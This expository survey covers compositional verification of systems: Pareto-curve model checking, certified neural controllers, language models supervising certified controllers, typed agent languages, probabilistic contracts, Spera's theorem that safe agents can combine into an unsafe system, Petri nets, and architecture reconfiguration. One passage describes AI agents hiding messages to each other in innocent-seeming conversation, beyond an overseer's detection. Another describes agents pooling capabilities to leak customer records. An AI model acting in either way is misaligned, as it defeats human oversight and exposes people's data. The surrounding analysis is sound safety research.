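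When a part is large, even the corners of its curve are too many, so the program calculates an inner and an outer approximation of the curve. It then replaces the part with a tiny process that has one action for each corner, joins these processes, and repeats. The inner approximations give a lower bound on the success of the whole system, and the outer ones give an upper bound. The paper proves that the replacement loses nothing when the curves are exact, which is a compositionality theorem in Libkind and Myers's sense. The diagrams come from category theory, but the proofs don't use it.

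This time the baseline was a program that builds the whole process and solves it with the model checker Storm. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 16 gigabytes of memory.

| Layout | States | By Pareto curves | As a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid of large rooms, one-way doors | 1.1 million | 24 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Chain of 2,000 large rooms | 21 million | 22 seconds | 258 seconds |
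| 250 × 250 grid of large rooms, one-way doors | 660 million | 141 seconds | Out of memory |
| 100 × 100 grid of small rooms, two-way doors | 850,000 | Out of time | 19 seconds |

The compositional method wins on very large systems made of repeated rooms with few exits. It loses badly in the last row, where a room can have four exits and its Pareto curve becomes a surface in four dimensions. All the benchmarks use between 3 and 16 distinct parts, so they provide little evidence about large systems whose components are all different.

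Small errors in the parts can also grow when the parts are combined. Watanabe and colleagues give an example in which a room sends the robot back with probability 0.99 and lets it through with a probability known only to lie between 0.001 and 0.009. If *p* is the chance of getting through on one attempt, the chance *x* of ever getting through satisfies *x* = *p* + 0.99*x*, so *x* = 100*p*. The bounds on *x* are therefore 0.1 and 0.9, and an uncertainty of 0.008 has become 0.8. In one experiment with a coarse setting, the final bounds were 1 apart and so gave no information. A finer setting took 88 seconds instead of 46 and brought them within 0.0007 of each other.

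This matters even more when the probabilities come from measurements. If *B*'s real chance of success from door 2 is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the mixed policy succeeds with probability 0.5 instead of 0.66, and the direct policy would have been better.

### Learning the parts separately

In *reinforcement learning*, a program finds a policy by trial and error. Learning a long task in one piece is slow, so researchers often divide it into subtasks. In *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, Bakirtzis and colleagues define a category whose objects are Markov decision processes, and they use colimits to glue tasks together. For a robot arm, "pick up the block" and "put the block on the shelf" share the states in which the arm is holding the block. Gluing the two processes along those states gives a process for the whole task.

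In *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle* (2024), Bakirtzis and colleagues tried the idea on robot-arm tasks and reported that it let them simplify skills and reuse them in new tasks. These results support the method as a way of learning, but they don't prove that a combined policy works, because the colimit joins the models of the tasks, not the policies trained for them. The first policy may end with the arm holding the block at an angle that never came up in the second policy's training. Like part *A* with its two doors, the first policy has to suit what comes next.

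An engineer can get a guarantee by measuring each trained policy's exit probabilities. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 independent runs are enough to estimate each probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. The engineer can then combine the estimates as Watanabe and colleagues combine their bounds, though a loop may make the estimates useless. The guarantee also stops holding if the robot later starts from states that were rare in the test runs.

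### Certificates for neural networks

For some networks, engineers can prove a contract outright. Take the vehicle whose next speed is 0.5*s* + 0.5*m*, and replace its planner with a small neural network. The planner still stores a command and outputs it, but its next command is now

*N*(*s*) = max(0, *s* − 4) + 0.5 × max(0, 10 − *s*).

Its contract assumes a speed between 0 and 10 and guarantees a command between 0 and 10. The certificate is the same condition on the stored command, so the engineer must show that *N*(*s*) lies between 0 and 10 for every speed *s* in the range. No finite number of tests can show this, because the range contains infinitely many speeds.

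A verifier can instead calculate with whole intervals. For *s* between 0 and 10, the first term is at most 6 and the second at most 5, so *N*(*s*) is at most 11. This is not good enough, although the network's true maximum is only 6. The estimate is loose because the two terms reach their largest values at different speeds. So the verifier splits the range in half:

- For *s* from 0 to 5, the terms are at most 1 and 5, which gives 6.
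- For *s* from 5 to 10, they are at most 6 and 2.5, which gives 8.5.

Neither term is ever negative, so this proves the planner's contract. The vehicle's next speed also stays between 0 and 10, and the composition rule applies to the planner and vehicle together. The proof does not depend on how the network was trained.

The certificate can itself be a neural network, which is useful for stability because a Lyapunov function is often difficult to guess by hand. A training program adjusts a network φ until it satisfies the Lyapunov inequality at many sample states. A verifier then tries to prove the inequality over the whole region. If it finds a state where the inequality fails, the program adds that state to the samples and trains again. Only the verifier has to be trustworthy, since a badly trained φ fails the check. In Capucci and Myers's framework, a network that passes would count like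 any other Lyapunov function, and the engineer would still need to find enough slack in the wiring.

The amount of computation required limits this approach. Halving the range of one input gives two cases, but halving the ranges of 50 inputs gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Good verifiers split only where necessary, which postpones the problem but does not remove it. Language models pose a further obstacle because "the answer is harmless" is not an inequality that a verifier could check.

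### A language model above a certified controller

Control engineers often limit what a language model can do instead of proving properties of the model itself. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which the model works as a slow supervisor. Every few seconds or minutes, it sets targets and limits for a conventional controller, which runs many times a second and has its own proof of stability. A late answer from the model then acts like a network delay, and a failed call acts like a lost message, so engineers can apply existing theory to both.

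Du and Chan treat a wrong answer as a disturbance. If the model should output θ* and outputs θ* + δ, they assume that large errors are rare:

the probability that |δ| > ε is at most β(ε).

If the controller is input-to-state stable, an error of limited size has a limited effect. In the vehicle, if the command is always within 2 of the ideal command, the speed eventually stays within about 2 of the ideal speed. But the assumption limits only the probability of a larger error. If that probability is 0.001 for each call, the chance of at least one such error in 100 calls may be as high as 0.1.

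Du and Chan present this argument as a template for designers, not a theorem. They call the widespread lack of formal stability proofs the field's central open problem, and they find that more capable models often have weaker formal assurance. β is the hardest part to supply because nobody can derive it from the model's design.

Suppose a filter between the model and the vehicle replaces any command above 10 with 10 and any command below 0 with 0. The filter is a lens that calculates with its values, and it satisfies the inward implication whatever the model outputs. The speed therefore never exceeds 10, even if the model is malicious. The same proof would hold if random numbers replaced the model, so it cannot show that the vehicle goes where its user wants.

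### Describing agents as categories

Here, an AI *agent* is a program that repeatedly calls a language model, uses tools to carry out the actions specified in the model's output, and feeds the results back to the model. Wang (2026), in *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents*, separates an intelligence phase, in which the user and the model produce a workflow, from an execution phase, in which agents carry it out. He defines categories for both phases.

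For the first phase, Wang breaks a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind current language models, into 20 types of basic operation, such as addition, averaging and layer normalization. An object of his category is a collection of these operations with labels and an order of execution. An arrow maps operations to operations, preserving their order, and may rename the labels if it does so consistently.

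This freedom shows that the category records little about a model's output. Suppose one network adds two numbers and compares the result with zero, while another multiplies them and makes the same comparison. Renaming "add" as "multiply" gives an isomorphism between the two networks, though they compute different things. Properties shared by all isomorphic objects therefore cannot determine what a trained model will answer. The definitions for the execution phase cover the order of steps in a workflow and the communication between them, so they too describe the program around the model.

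### Types for agent programs

Liu (2026) proves more about the surrounding program in *λ_A*. λ_A is a small programming language for agents, based on the typed lambda calculus. Every expression has a type, such as "function from text to text", which is the type of a model call. Other constructs chain two agents, choose between branches, call a tool, check an output, store a memory or repeat a loop at most *n* times.

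The main theorem is *type safety*. A program with correct types either produces a result of the promised type or stops at a failed output check, which the program can report. Another theorem is that a loop with a limit of *n* ends if every call to a model or tool ends. Liu checked the proofs with Coq, a program that verifies each logical step. They cover 42 theorems in 1,519 lines, with no steps assumed without proof.

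Liu's theorems rest on the strong assumptions that the model always returns the same text for the same input and that tools always return. Under these assumptions, a model that answers every question with "Paris" satisfies the type as well as a good model does.

Liu's numerical bounds also need care. Liu states that such a loop runs for at most *n* rounds, but the proof assumes that each round calls the loop again at most once, which the typing rule does not enforce. A loop body that calls the loop twice in succession is well typed, and with *n* = 20 it could run for 2²⁰ − 1 rounds, more than a million. The bound is right for ordinary agent loops, which continue only once per round. The cost estimate is also inconsistent. For 20 rounds at one cent per call, Liu first gives a maximum of 20 cents, counting one call per round, but later gives 40 cents because each round calls both the model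 and a tool.

Liu also used the calculus to look for mistakes in real agents. Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file that names the model, its instructions and its tools. A checking program translated 835 such files from GitHub into λ_A and reported an error in 786 of them (94.1%). Common errors were missing instructions for the model and the lack of a tool for ending the loop.

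Few of these reports prove that an agent is broken. More than half of the files came from CrewAI, a framework whose users define tools in Python rather than in the file. Liu inspected 50 of the errors reported for other frameworks and found that 27 were real. In the other 23, the code or the settings supplied what the file lacked. When the checker also read the Python code, only one of those false alarms remained. In a separate test, Liu put 42 faults into working configurations, and the checker found them all.

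Of the 835 files, 88 had no tool for ending the loop and no other visible way of stopping. A formal description of the program can reveal this sort of fault. The study also shows that a configuration file is often only part of the component, so a proof about the file alone may leave out code that affects the result.

### Contracts that hold with a given probability

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) want guarantees about what an LLM agent does. Their position paper, *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required for Safe LLM Agent*, proposes three layers of checks, each with a contract that holds with a stated probability. The example is a care robot that has to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water if someone needs it, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

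| Layer | When it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes anything | It rejects a plan that leaves out the water. |
| Operational | Once sensors have reported, before the robot moves | It blocks the visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. |
| Functional | While the robot moves | It keeps the motion within safe limits. |

The guarantee of each layer supplies the assumption of the next. If U, O and F stand for the three guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives

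Pr(U, O and F) = Pr(U) × Pr(O given U) × Pr(F given U and O).

With values of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the whole is safe with probability 0.941. Often an engineer knows only how likely each guarantee is on its own, not how the failures are related. The probability that all three hold is still at least their sum minus 2, which is 0.94 for the same values. If each were only 0.6, this formula would give −0.2, which is not a useful bound. Even 0.94 is modest for a robot that works all day, since the chance of at least one failure in ten such tasks could be as high as 0.6.

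Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single layer can be enough, because the facts it would need become available at different times. For example, nobody can tell from the plan alone that Room 15 is closed. The argument is convincing about when to check, but less so about how many components a designer needs, because one program could make all three checks, and Bensalem and colleagues count such a program as implicitly containing the three layers.

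The chain rule is a theorem, but its probabilities have to be estimated by observing the agent, so this approach describes the model's behaviour only if the measurements are sound. Estimates from ordinary requests are also little guide to what happens when an attacker writes the text that the model reads. Bensalem and colleagues list three open problems. The first is estimating the probabilities, since successive steps of an agent influence one another and are not independent samples. The second is that conditions drift after deployment, which can make an old estimate wrong. The third is extending the contracts to several agents, whose actions change the conditions in which the others work.

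## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Suppose a company runs two AI agents. One can read customer records but cannot send anything outside the company. The other can send email but cannot access the records. Neither can leak a record alone, but together they may be able to. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) turns this observation into a theorem and concludes that checks on individual agents can never be enough to guarantee that a system is safe. This result is compatible with the compositionality theorems, though it appears to contradict them, because it starts from different facts about the parts.

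### Two harmless agents

Spera's argument has five premises:

1. A system has a finite set of *capabilities*, such as reading records or sending email. Using a capability does not use it up.
2. Rules produce new capabilities from existing ones, and a rule fires only when all its preconditions are present. Here, "read" and "send" together produce "leak".
3. The *closure* of a set *A* of capabilities, written cl(*A*), contains *A* and everything the rules can eventually produce from it.
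4. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability. Here only "leak" is forbidden.
5. Agents that work together have all of their capabilities in common.

The closure of {read} is {read}, and the closure of {send} is {send}, so each agent is safe on its own. The closure of {read, send} is {read, send, leak}, so the pair is unsafe.

The example depends on a rule with two preconditions. If every rule had only one, any capability the pair could reach would trace back to a single capability that one agent already had, so that agent could have reached it alone.

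It also depends on the fifth premise, which does not account for how the agents are connected. If the reading agent has no channel to the sending agent, the pair cannot leak anything, but the model still classifies it as unsafe.

### Verdicts and closures

A compositionality theorem needs a rule that calculates a fact about the whole from the same kind of fact about the parts. No such rule exists if the only fact is whether something is safe. The reading agent and the sending agent are each safe, but joining them produces an unsafe system. Joining the reading agent to a second reading agent in the same way produces a safe one. The rule would have the same inputs in both cases, "safe" and "safe", so it could not give the right answer for both.

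If the fact is the closure, a rule does exist:

cl(*A* ∪ *B*) = cl(cl(*A*) ∪ cl(*B*)).

To find what two agents can reach together, we take everything that either can reach alone and apply the rules again. For the two agents in the example, this correctly gives {read, send, leak}. We can't do this calculation from the safety verdicts alone, because they don't record what each agent can reach. Worst-case times similarly left out information we needed for the text-shortening and sorting functions.

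A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe when we remove any one of them. Spera also proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set, such as {read, send}. Anyone with the agents' lists of capabilities and the rules can therefore check whether the group is safe without examining how the agents work.

The theorem shows only that the safety of each part does not by itself guarantee the safety of the whole. The paper claims more broadly that an architecture which validates components individually and then composes them has no formal guarantee of safety. This is too strong, because engineers can validate the planner and the vehicle separately and still guarantee the speed limit by also checking the wiring between them.

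### How common joint dependencies are

Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several tools, taken from two public benchmarks, and counted those in which at least one step needed a combination of capabilities. In the paper's travel-booking example, booking a flight requires both an optimised price and a visa check.

| Benchmark | Share with a joint dependency | How the dependencies were identified |
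|---|---|---|
| ToolBench G3 | 47.4% | An automatic rule applied to the records |
| TaskBench DAG | 36.5% | Dependency graphs supplied with the benchmark |
| Both | 42.6% (383 of 900) | |

Two people also labelled a tenth of the ToolBench records by hand. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect. This shows that people can apply the definition fairly consistently, but it does not measure how often the automatic rule is right. Spera concedes that the rule may systematically count too many or too few dependencies, and plans to repeat the study on two other benchmarks with independent labels.

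The 42.6% figure measures how often agents' tasks have the structure that the theorem requires. It does not measure danger, since most joint dependencies are as harmless as the one in the flight booking. Spera does not claim that any of these records shows a safety incident.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, Spera, at the company Minerva CQ, and carries a notice that a provisional patent covers its methods. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is old. The same effect occurs in systems of if-then rules and in Petri nets, and security researchers have for decades studied attackers who combine privileges. Spera claims the application to AI agents as the paper's contribution.

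Some of the paper's other theorems are wrong. One is that returns diminish, meaning that a new capability never enlarges the closure of a larger set by more than that of a smaller one. But adding "send" to the empty set yields one new capability, while adding it to {read} yields two. Another is that recognising a minimal unsafe set is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. But a program only has to check that the set is unsafe and that removing any one member makes it safe. For a set of ten capabilities, that takes eleven closure computations, each of which is fast.

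Spera also offers a map of everything an agent could safely acquire. The proof that the map is complete relies on the lemma that every safe new capability must supply the last missing precondition of some rule. The lemma fails if a rule lacks two preconditions and the agent acquires one of them. These errors don't affect the central theorem, but they undermine the methods the paper builds around it for choosing and auditing capabilities.

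### Whether contracts answer the objection

A defender of contracts can reply that "this agent cannot leak a record" describes an agent in isolation, while a contract also states what the agent assumes about its surroundings. For example, the sending agent's contract might guarantee that its emails contain no customer record, assuming that the text it receives contains none. The reading agent outputs a customer record, so if someone connects the two, the wiring check fails and nobody can certify the system.

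Spera correctly objects that the danger arises without any component breaking its guarantee, but contracts routinely handle such cases. For example, the planner that sent its commands in kilometres per hour kept its guarantee, and the wiring check still exposed the mistake.

The reply is harder to defend when nobody wrote down the assumption. Suppose the sending agent's designers never considered customer records. If they still claim that its emails contain none, they cannot prove it, because the agent copies whatever text it receives. If they claim only that it sends the text it receives, the agent passes its check, but the two agents' guarantees no longer imply that records stay inside the company. The proof fails in either case, so a missing assumption cannot produce a false guarantee if the model is accurate.

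But if nobody required that records stay inside the company, the engineers may prove every requirement on their list while the leak remains possible. The model must also include the path that leads to the harm. Spera's method has the same limits, since someone has to list the forbidden capabilities and the rules that lead to them.

Proofs with gaps are also common in practice. Rushby points out that designers who develop two components without knowing about each other's work would need luck or unusual foresight to write assumptions and guarantees that fit. One remedy he describes is to design the first component, then calculate the weakest conditions its surroundings must meet for it to work. If the component is already a concrete state machine, a learning algorithm can calculate these conditions automatically.

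Spera's minimal unsafe sets can supply such conditions for agents. The set {read, send} means that the reading agent is safe only among agents that cannot send. The designers can then write this down as an assumption, even though they never thought of it when they built the agent. Calculating these sets still depends on having a complete list of rules.

### When the parts only bound the whole

Category theorists describe this kind of gap with *lax functors*. A lax functor replaces the functor equation *F*(*g* ∘ *f*) = *F*(*g*) ∘ *F*(*f*) with a comparison in one direction. If *F* assigns to each system a relation that records which inputs can lead to which outputs, the comparison is

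*F*(*g*) ∘ *F*(*f*) ⊆ *F*(*g* ∘ *f*).

Everything we find by composing the relations can really happen, but the whole may do more.

*Open Petri Nets* (Baez and Master, 2018) gives a small example. In a Petri net, *tokens* sit in *places*, and each transition in this example moves a token from one place to another. Net *P* has the input *A*, net *Q* has the output *E*, and the two nets share the places *B*, *C* and *D*.

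| Net | Transitions | What it can do from its inputs to its outputs |
|---|---|---|
| *P* | *A* → *B*, *C* → *D* | Turn *n* tokens at *A* into *n* tokens at *B* |
| *Q* | *B* → *C*, *D* → *E* | Turn *n* tokens at *D* into *n* tokens at *E* |
| Both, connected | *A* → *B* → *C* → *D* → *E* | Turn *n* tokens at *A* into *n* tokens at *E* |

The relations include only processes that leave no tokens behind. *P* delivers all its tokens to *B*, while *Q* can bring tokens to *E* only if they start at *D*. The two relations therefore match only when there are no tokens, and their composite contains only (0, 0). In the connected net, a token can pass from *P* to *Q*, return to *P* and enter *Q* again, so the net's actual relation contains (*n*, *n*) for every *n*. Composing the relations leaves out this route because it lets tokens cross from *P* to *Q* only once.

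Suppose no token is allowed to reach place *E*. An engineer who composed the two relations would wrongly conclude that the system is safe. Proving safety requires an upper bound, which covers everything the system might do, but a lax functor of this kind gives a lower bound.

A contract sets an upper bound on what a component can do. For example, *P*'s contract might assume that no token arrives at *C* from outside and guarantee that none arrives at *D*. *Q* moves tokens to *C*, so the wiring check fails and correctly prevents a proof.

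*Obstructions to Compositionality* (Puca, Hadzihasanovic and colleagues, 2023) classifies what a lax functor misses. In its example, a path zigzags between two graphs just as the token does between the nets. The only obstruction is the connection between the start and the end of that path. Merging two of the vertices where the graphs meet makes the first graph lead directly to the start of the second graph's path, and the obstruction disappears.

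The gap is sometimes useful, as with entanglement in quantum mechanics, where a joint state cannot be built from separate states of the parts. Puca and colleagues apply their method to this case too. They have so far worked out only simple examples, and leave harder ones to later work.

Baez and Master also show how to close the gap for Petri nets by recording every process each net can carry out. The record for *P* then includes moving a token from *C* to *D*, even though no token can get from *A* to *C* within *P*. Gluing the records together gives exactly the processes of the connected net, including the one from *A* to *E*.

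Even with this theorem, finding a dangerous process can be hard, because deciding whether a Petri net can get from one arrangement of tokens to another takes at least exponential space in the worst case.

Baez and Master conjecture that the simpler relations compose exactly when no transition puts tokens into a net's input places or takes them from its output places. This is plausible because tokens could then never return from *Q* to *P*, so all of *P*'s steps could happen before any of *Q*'s. The example fails this condition because *P* takes tokens from *C*, one of its output places.

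### Emergence and the choice of what to observe

People often call behaviour *emergent* when it appears only after the parts interact. Adam (2017), in *Systems, generativity and interactional effects*, developed a mathematical theory of such behaviour, which includes contagion and cascading failures. Adam and Dahleh (2019), in *Generativity and Interactional Effects*, summarise part of it. They write *s* ∨ *t* for the combination of systems *s* and *t*, and use a function φ, the *veil*, to keep what an observer sees of a system and hide the rest. A *generative effect* occurs when

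φ(*s* ∨ *t*) ≠ φ(*s*) ∨ φ(*t*).

In one example, a system is a graph of three nodes that all start white. Each node has a threshold *k*, and it turns black permanently once at least *k* of its neighbours are black. A node with threshold 0 turns black immediately. Combining two systems means keeping the lower threshold at each node. The observer sees only which nodes end up black.

The two agents fit this example if we put "leak" between "read" and "send", so that it is a neighbour of both:

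| System | Threshold of "read" | Threshold of "leak" | Threshold of "send" | Black at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | 0 | 2 | ∞ | read |
| Sending agent | ∞ | 2 | 0 | send |
| Both | 0 | 2 | 0 | read, leak, send |

An observer who sees only the black nodes cannot explain the leak from what the agents do separately. An observer who also sees the thresholds can calculate the combined thresholds and predict the leak. The effect also vanishes for an observer who sees nothing, because there is nothing to explain. Adam and Dahleh conclude that generative effects depend on what we choose to observe as well as on the system. Likewise, the claim that safety is non-compositional is incomplete until we specify which facts about the parts are available.

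Adam and Dahleh's definition of a veil requires every observation to have a simplest system that would account for it. Mathematicians call such a pairing of systems with observations a *Galois connection*. *On the mathematical structure of cascade effects and emergent phenomena* (Adam and Dahleh, 2019) argues that this is the structure that lets these phenomena arise.

Adam and Dahleh also want to calculate how much hidden information the parts must reveal. They propose extracting from each system an algebraic object that encodes its potential to produce new effects, then using these objects to relate what we observe of the whole to what we observe of the parts. Their overview only sketches the general solution.

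### Secrets that leak when machines are connected

In a classic case from computer security, Daryl McCullough showed in the late 1980s that two systems that leak no secrets on their own can leak them once connected. The following example, similar to his, uses single bits. The symbol ⊕ means addition with 1 ⊕ 1 = 0, so adding the same bit twice cancels it.

Machine *A* holds a secret bit *h*. It picks a random bit *r* and sends it on a private wire. It then receives a bit *s* on another private wire and publishes *p* = *h* ⊕ *r* ⊕ *s*. Someone who sees only *p* learns nothing about *h* as long as *s* does not depend on *r*, because *r* makes both values of *p* equally likely.

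Machine *B* receives *r* privately. It picks a random bit *s*, sends it out privately and publishes *q* = *r* ⊕ *s*. Someone who sees only *q* learns nothing about *r*.

Now connect the private wires, so that *B* receives *A*'s bit and *A* receives *B*'s.

| *r* | *s* | *q* | *p* if *h* = 0 | *p* if *h* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

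The published bits are equal exactly when *h* = 0, so anyone who sees both learns the secret, even though both machines work as designed and nobody can see the private wires.

We can check the vehicle's speed limit by examining each run separately, but to check secrecy we have to compare runs. For every run with *h* = 0, there must be another with *h* = 1 and the same published bits. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider later named such requirements *hyperproperties*, conditions on the whole set of a system's runs.

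Connecting a machine to others rules out some of the runs it could have had with other inputs. A speed limit that holds on every run still holds on the runs that remain, but secrecy can fail because it depends on the alternative runs being possible. After the connection, no run with *h* = 1 publishes two equal bits, so an observer who sees two equal bits learns that *h* is not 1.

This example also shows a limit of the contract-based reply. Machine *A* keeps *h* secret only if the bit *s* does not depend on *r* in a way an observer can exploit. If someone returned *r* to it as *s*, it would publish *h*. A contract that lists acceptable values of *s* cannot express this assumption, because 0 and 1 are both acceptable. McCullough proposed a stronger security condition, *restrictiveness*, that is preserved when machines are connected, but it requires designers to prove more about each machine.

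Blocking communication altogether is simpler. According to Rushby, partitioning can be enough to guarantee that no information flows from one program to another. But many secure systems have to release some information, and they pass it through a program that removes the secret parts. Partitioning can stop data from bypassing that program, but somebody still has to prove that the program removes the secrets. In the example, machine *A* has this role. It publishes a masked version of *h*, but the mask fails because of how *A* is connected.

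### Interactions outside the declared interface

So far, every harmful interaction has used a connection that the model could represent. A shared battery can connect components that have no declared connection. Suppose a drone's battery supplies at most 100 watts, its motor needs up to 80, and its radio needs up to 30 while transmitting. The motor receives speed commands and the radio receives messages, so the wiring diagram shows no wire between them. Each works when tested separately. If the radio transmits while the motor is running at full power, together they need 110 watts, so the voltage drops and the motor slows down.

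Adam and Dahleh give an abstract example with this structure. Suppose the motor is fast when the battery is strong and slow when the battery is weak, and we observe only the motor. Either speed is then possible. If the radio weakens the battery, both speeds still appear possible, because this change does not directly restrict the motor's speed. In the full system, however, the motor can only be slow, because its speed depends on the battery, which we chose not to observe.

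Engineers can repair the model by adding the battery as a component. The motor then assumes a supply of 80 watts, the radio assumes 30, and the battery guarantees a total of 100. The wiring check fails because the motor and radio together need 110 watts. A controller that limits the motor to 70 watts during transmissions would fix the design, provided the motor's contract allows the lower speed. The mathematics is easy once somebody has thought of the battery, but category theory gives no method for noticing that the model lacks it.

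Rushby distinguishes interactions along a path that nobody anticipated, like the one through the battery, from unexpected behaviour along a known path. When the path is known, engineers can either put a monitor on it to block unwanted messages or prove that the interaction is correct.

AI agents that exchange ordinary text are hard to monitor. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) describe two agents that hide messages to each other in a seemingly innocent conversation on a message board. They warn that even an overseer who reads everything may be unable to tell such an exchange from a harmless one. An interface that permits any text therefore permits messages that its designers did not intend. The paper deliberately looks ahead to threats that people have not yet widely observed, so it does not establish how often agents behave this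 way.

Rushby recommends using partitioning to remove as many unanticipated paths as possible. On a shared computer, a small, carefully verified program can keep other programs from writing into one another's memory or monopolising the processor. On a shared network, a faulty component might transmit constantly and block the others, so additional components have to control when each component may transmit. These additional components can also fail, for example when radiation disturbs the hardware, so the evidence that the system's parts are separate has to cover them.

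## Changing the architecture while the system runs

The proof that the vehicle never exceeds 10 metres per second assumes that the vehicle's components and wiring stay the same. But engineers often have to replace a faulty component, add a new one or change a connection in a system they cannot switch off. Such a change is called a *reconfiguration*.

### What a change must preserve

A changed system has *integrity* if it meets three conditions:

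- Its components and connections still form an architecture that the designers permit.
- It keeps its earlier guarantees.
- Untrusted components do not influence it in ways that the designers forbid.

A system can fail any one of these while meeting the other two. Suppose the vehicle has a display, which must receive the speed from the vehicle itself. The designers allow a booster between the planner and the vehicle. They also let a passenger's app request the arrival time from the planner, as long as the app cannot affect the speed.

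| Change | Permitted architecture | Speed at most 10 | No influence from the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer connects the display to the planner instead of the vehicle. | No | Yes | Yes |
| An engineer inserts a booster that may send commands of 12. | Yes | No | Yes |
| A passenger installs an app, and the planner commands a speed of 0 whenever it answers the app. | Yes | Yes | No |

With the app installed, a passenger can stop the vehicle by repeatedly asking for the arrival time. A monitor that checks only the speed limit would not detect this, because 0 is an acceptable speed. As with secrecy, an engineer has to compare runs to check that the vehicle moves in the same way whatever the app asks.

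Attackers also change systems. Bakirtzis, Genovese and Fleming (2021), in *Yoneda Hacking*, distinguish attacks that *rewire* a system from attacks that *rewrite* a component. Rewiring manipulates the interactions between components, for example by feeding wrong values to a drone's sensor. Rewriting changes a component itself, as when an attacker takes control of the drone's GPS.

The distinction also reduces the checking needed after legitimate changes. If an engineer only rewires the components, only the wiring check has to be redone. If the engineer rewrites a component, that component needs a new proof, but the old wiring check still holds as long as the component satisfies its old contract.

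### Graph rewriting

*Graph rewriting* uses rules to describe changes to an architecture. The architecture is a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges. Each rule consists of a pattern *L* to look for, a part *K* of the pattern to keep, and a replacement *R* that also contains *K*.

Take an architecture *M* with three nodes, planner → vehicle → display. The following rule inserts a booster:

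| Graph | Contents |
|---|---|
| *L* | planner → vehicle |
| *K* | planner and vehicle, with no connection |
| *R* | planner → booster → vehicle |

Applying the rule takes three steps:

1. Find a copy of *L* in *M*. Here it consists of the planner, the vehicle and the connection between them.
2. Remove whatever belongs to *L* but not to *K*. This deletes the connection and leaves a graph *C*, which contains the planner on its own and vehicle → display.
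3. Add whatever belongs to *R* but not to *K*. This adds the booster and its two connections, and gives the new architecture *N*, planner → booster → vehicle → display.

The rule does not mention the display, so it would work just as well in an architecture with a hundred other components.

Both *M* and *N* are colimits. Gluing *L* to *C* along *K* gives *M*, and gluing *R* to *C* along *K* gives *N*. A colimit of this shape is a *pushout*, and this way of applying rules is the *double pushout* approach.

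The second step is not always possible. Suppose a rule removes the vehicle, so that *L* is planner → vehicle while *K* and *R* contain only the planner. Deleting the vehicle from *M* would leave the display with a connection that has no source. No graph *C* gives *M* when glued to *L*, so the rule does not apply until the engineer disconnects the display.

Designers can specify the permitted architectures with one more graph, *T*, which contains each kind of component and each permitted kind of connection. An architecture is permitted if it has an arrow to *T* that sends every component to its kind and every connection to a permitted kind. Suppose *M* and the three graphs of the rule have such arrows, and the arrows agree. *C* is part of *M*, so it also has an arrow to *T*. Because *N* is the colimit of *R* and *C*, its universal property gives exactly one arrow from *N* to *T* that agrees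 with both. The new architecture is therefore permitted and needs no separate check.

This method can only restrict which kinds of component may connect to which. It cannot require the system to have exactly one booster, because two boosters can map to the same node of *T*. It also cannot enforce the speed limit, because a booster that may send 12 can be of the same kind as one that never exceeds 10.

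### Luggage carts and bank accounts

CommUnity describes programs and the connections between them but not changes to those connections. *A Graph Transformation Approach to Software Architecture Reconfiguration* (Wermelinger and Fiadeiro, 2002) adds such changes through graph rewriting and proves that every change made by its rules results in a permitted architecture. Each graph node is a program together with the current values of its variables, so a rule can depend on those values.

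In their example, carts carry bags around a circular airport track. A cart moves one place at a time and stops to load or unload. When one cart is directly behind another, a rule connects their "move" actions so that the cart behind can move only if the cart in front moves too. When the cart in front gets further ahead, the opposite rule removes the connection.

After each step of the programs, the system applies rules until no more apply, so the necessary connections are in place before any cart moves again. A cart's program therefore does not need the other carts' positions. If all the carts start in different places, they can never collide, because a cart can enter an occupied place only if the cart there leaves in the same step. The absence of collisions depends on what the rules do and does not follow from the theorem about permitted architectures.

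Suppose the airport then wants to count how many laps each cart makes and how many bags it carries. A rule replaces an old cart with a new one that has counters. The new cart takes over the old cart's location, destination and bag. Its lap counter starts at 0, and its bag counter starts at 1 if the cart is carrying a bag and at 0 otherwise. The system checks that these values satisfy the new program's starting condition. It replaces a cart only when the cart has no connections to other components, so a cart in heavy traffic may have to wait.

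Wermelinger and Fiadeiro point out that the designer also has to duplicate the other rules for the new carts, and that the duplicates must cover pairs of one old and one new cart. Otherwise an old cart directly behind a new one would have no connection to it and could run into the new cart while it was unloading, even though the architecture was permitted the whole time.

Users can also change the rules and the graph of permitted connections between steps, including in ways nobody planned at the start. The theorem's guarantee then holds only for the current version of that graph.

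CommUnity also has a theorem about replacing components. *A Graph Based Architectural (Re)configuration Language* (Wermelinger, Lopes and Fiadeiro, 2001) defines when one program refines another. The refining program must keep the original's interface, and it may not allow an action in a state where the original forbids it. If a program replaces one that it refines, the new system refines the old one.

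The example is a bank. The program for a normal account places no limit on withdrawals, and the connection between the account and the customer supplies the limit. The program for a salary account refines it by refusing any withdrawal that would take the overdraft above the customer's salary. The theorem therefore covers a change from a normal account to a salary account, but not the reverse change, which the bank makes automatically when an account's average balance falls below zero.

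### Workers that share resources

Reo is a language for connecting programs through channels, some of which can store data. *Modeling dynamic reconfigurations in Reo using high-level replacement systems* (Krause, Maraikar and colleagues, 2011) uses double pushouts to change these connections. In its example, several workers share resources, and only one worker can use a resource at a time. An unused resource sits in a buffer that holds one item. Rules add and delete workers and resources.

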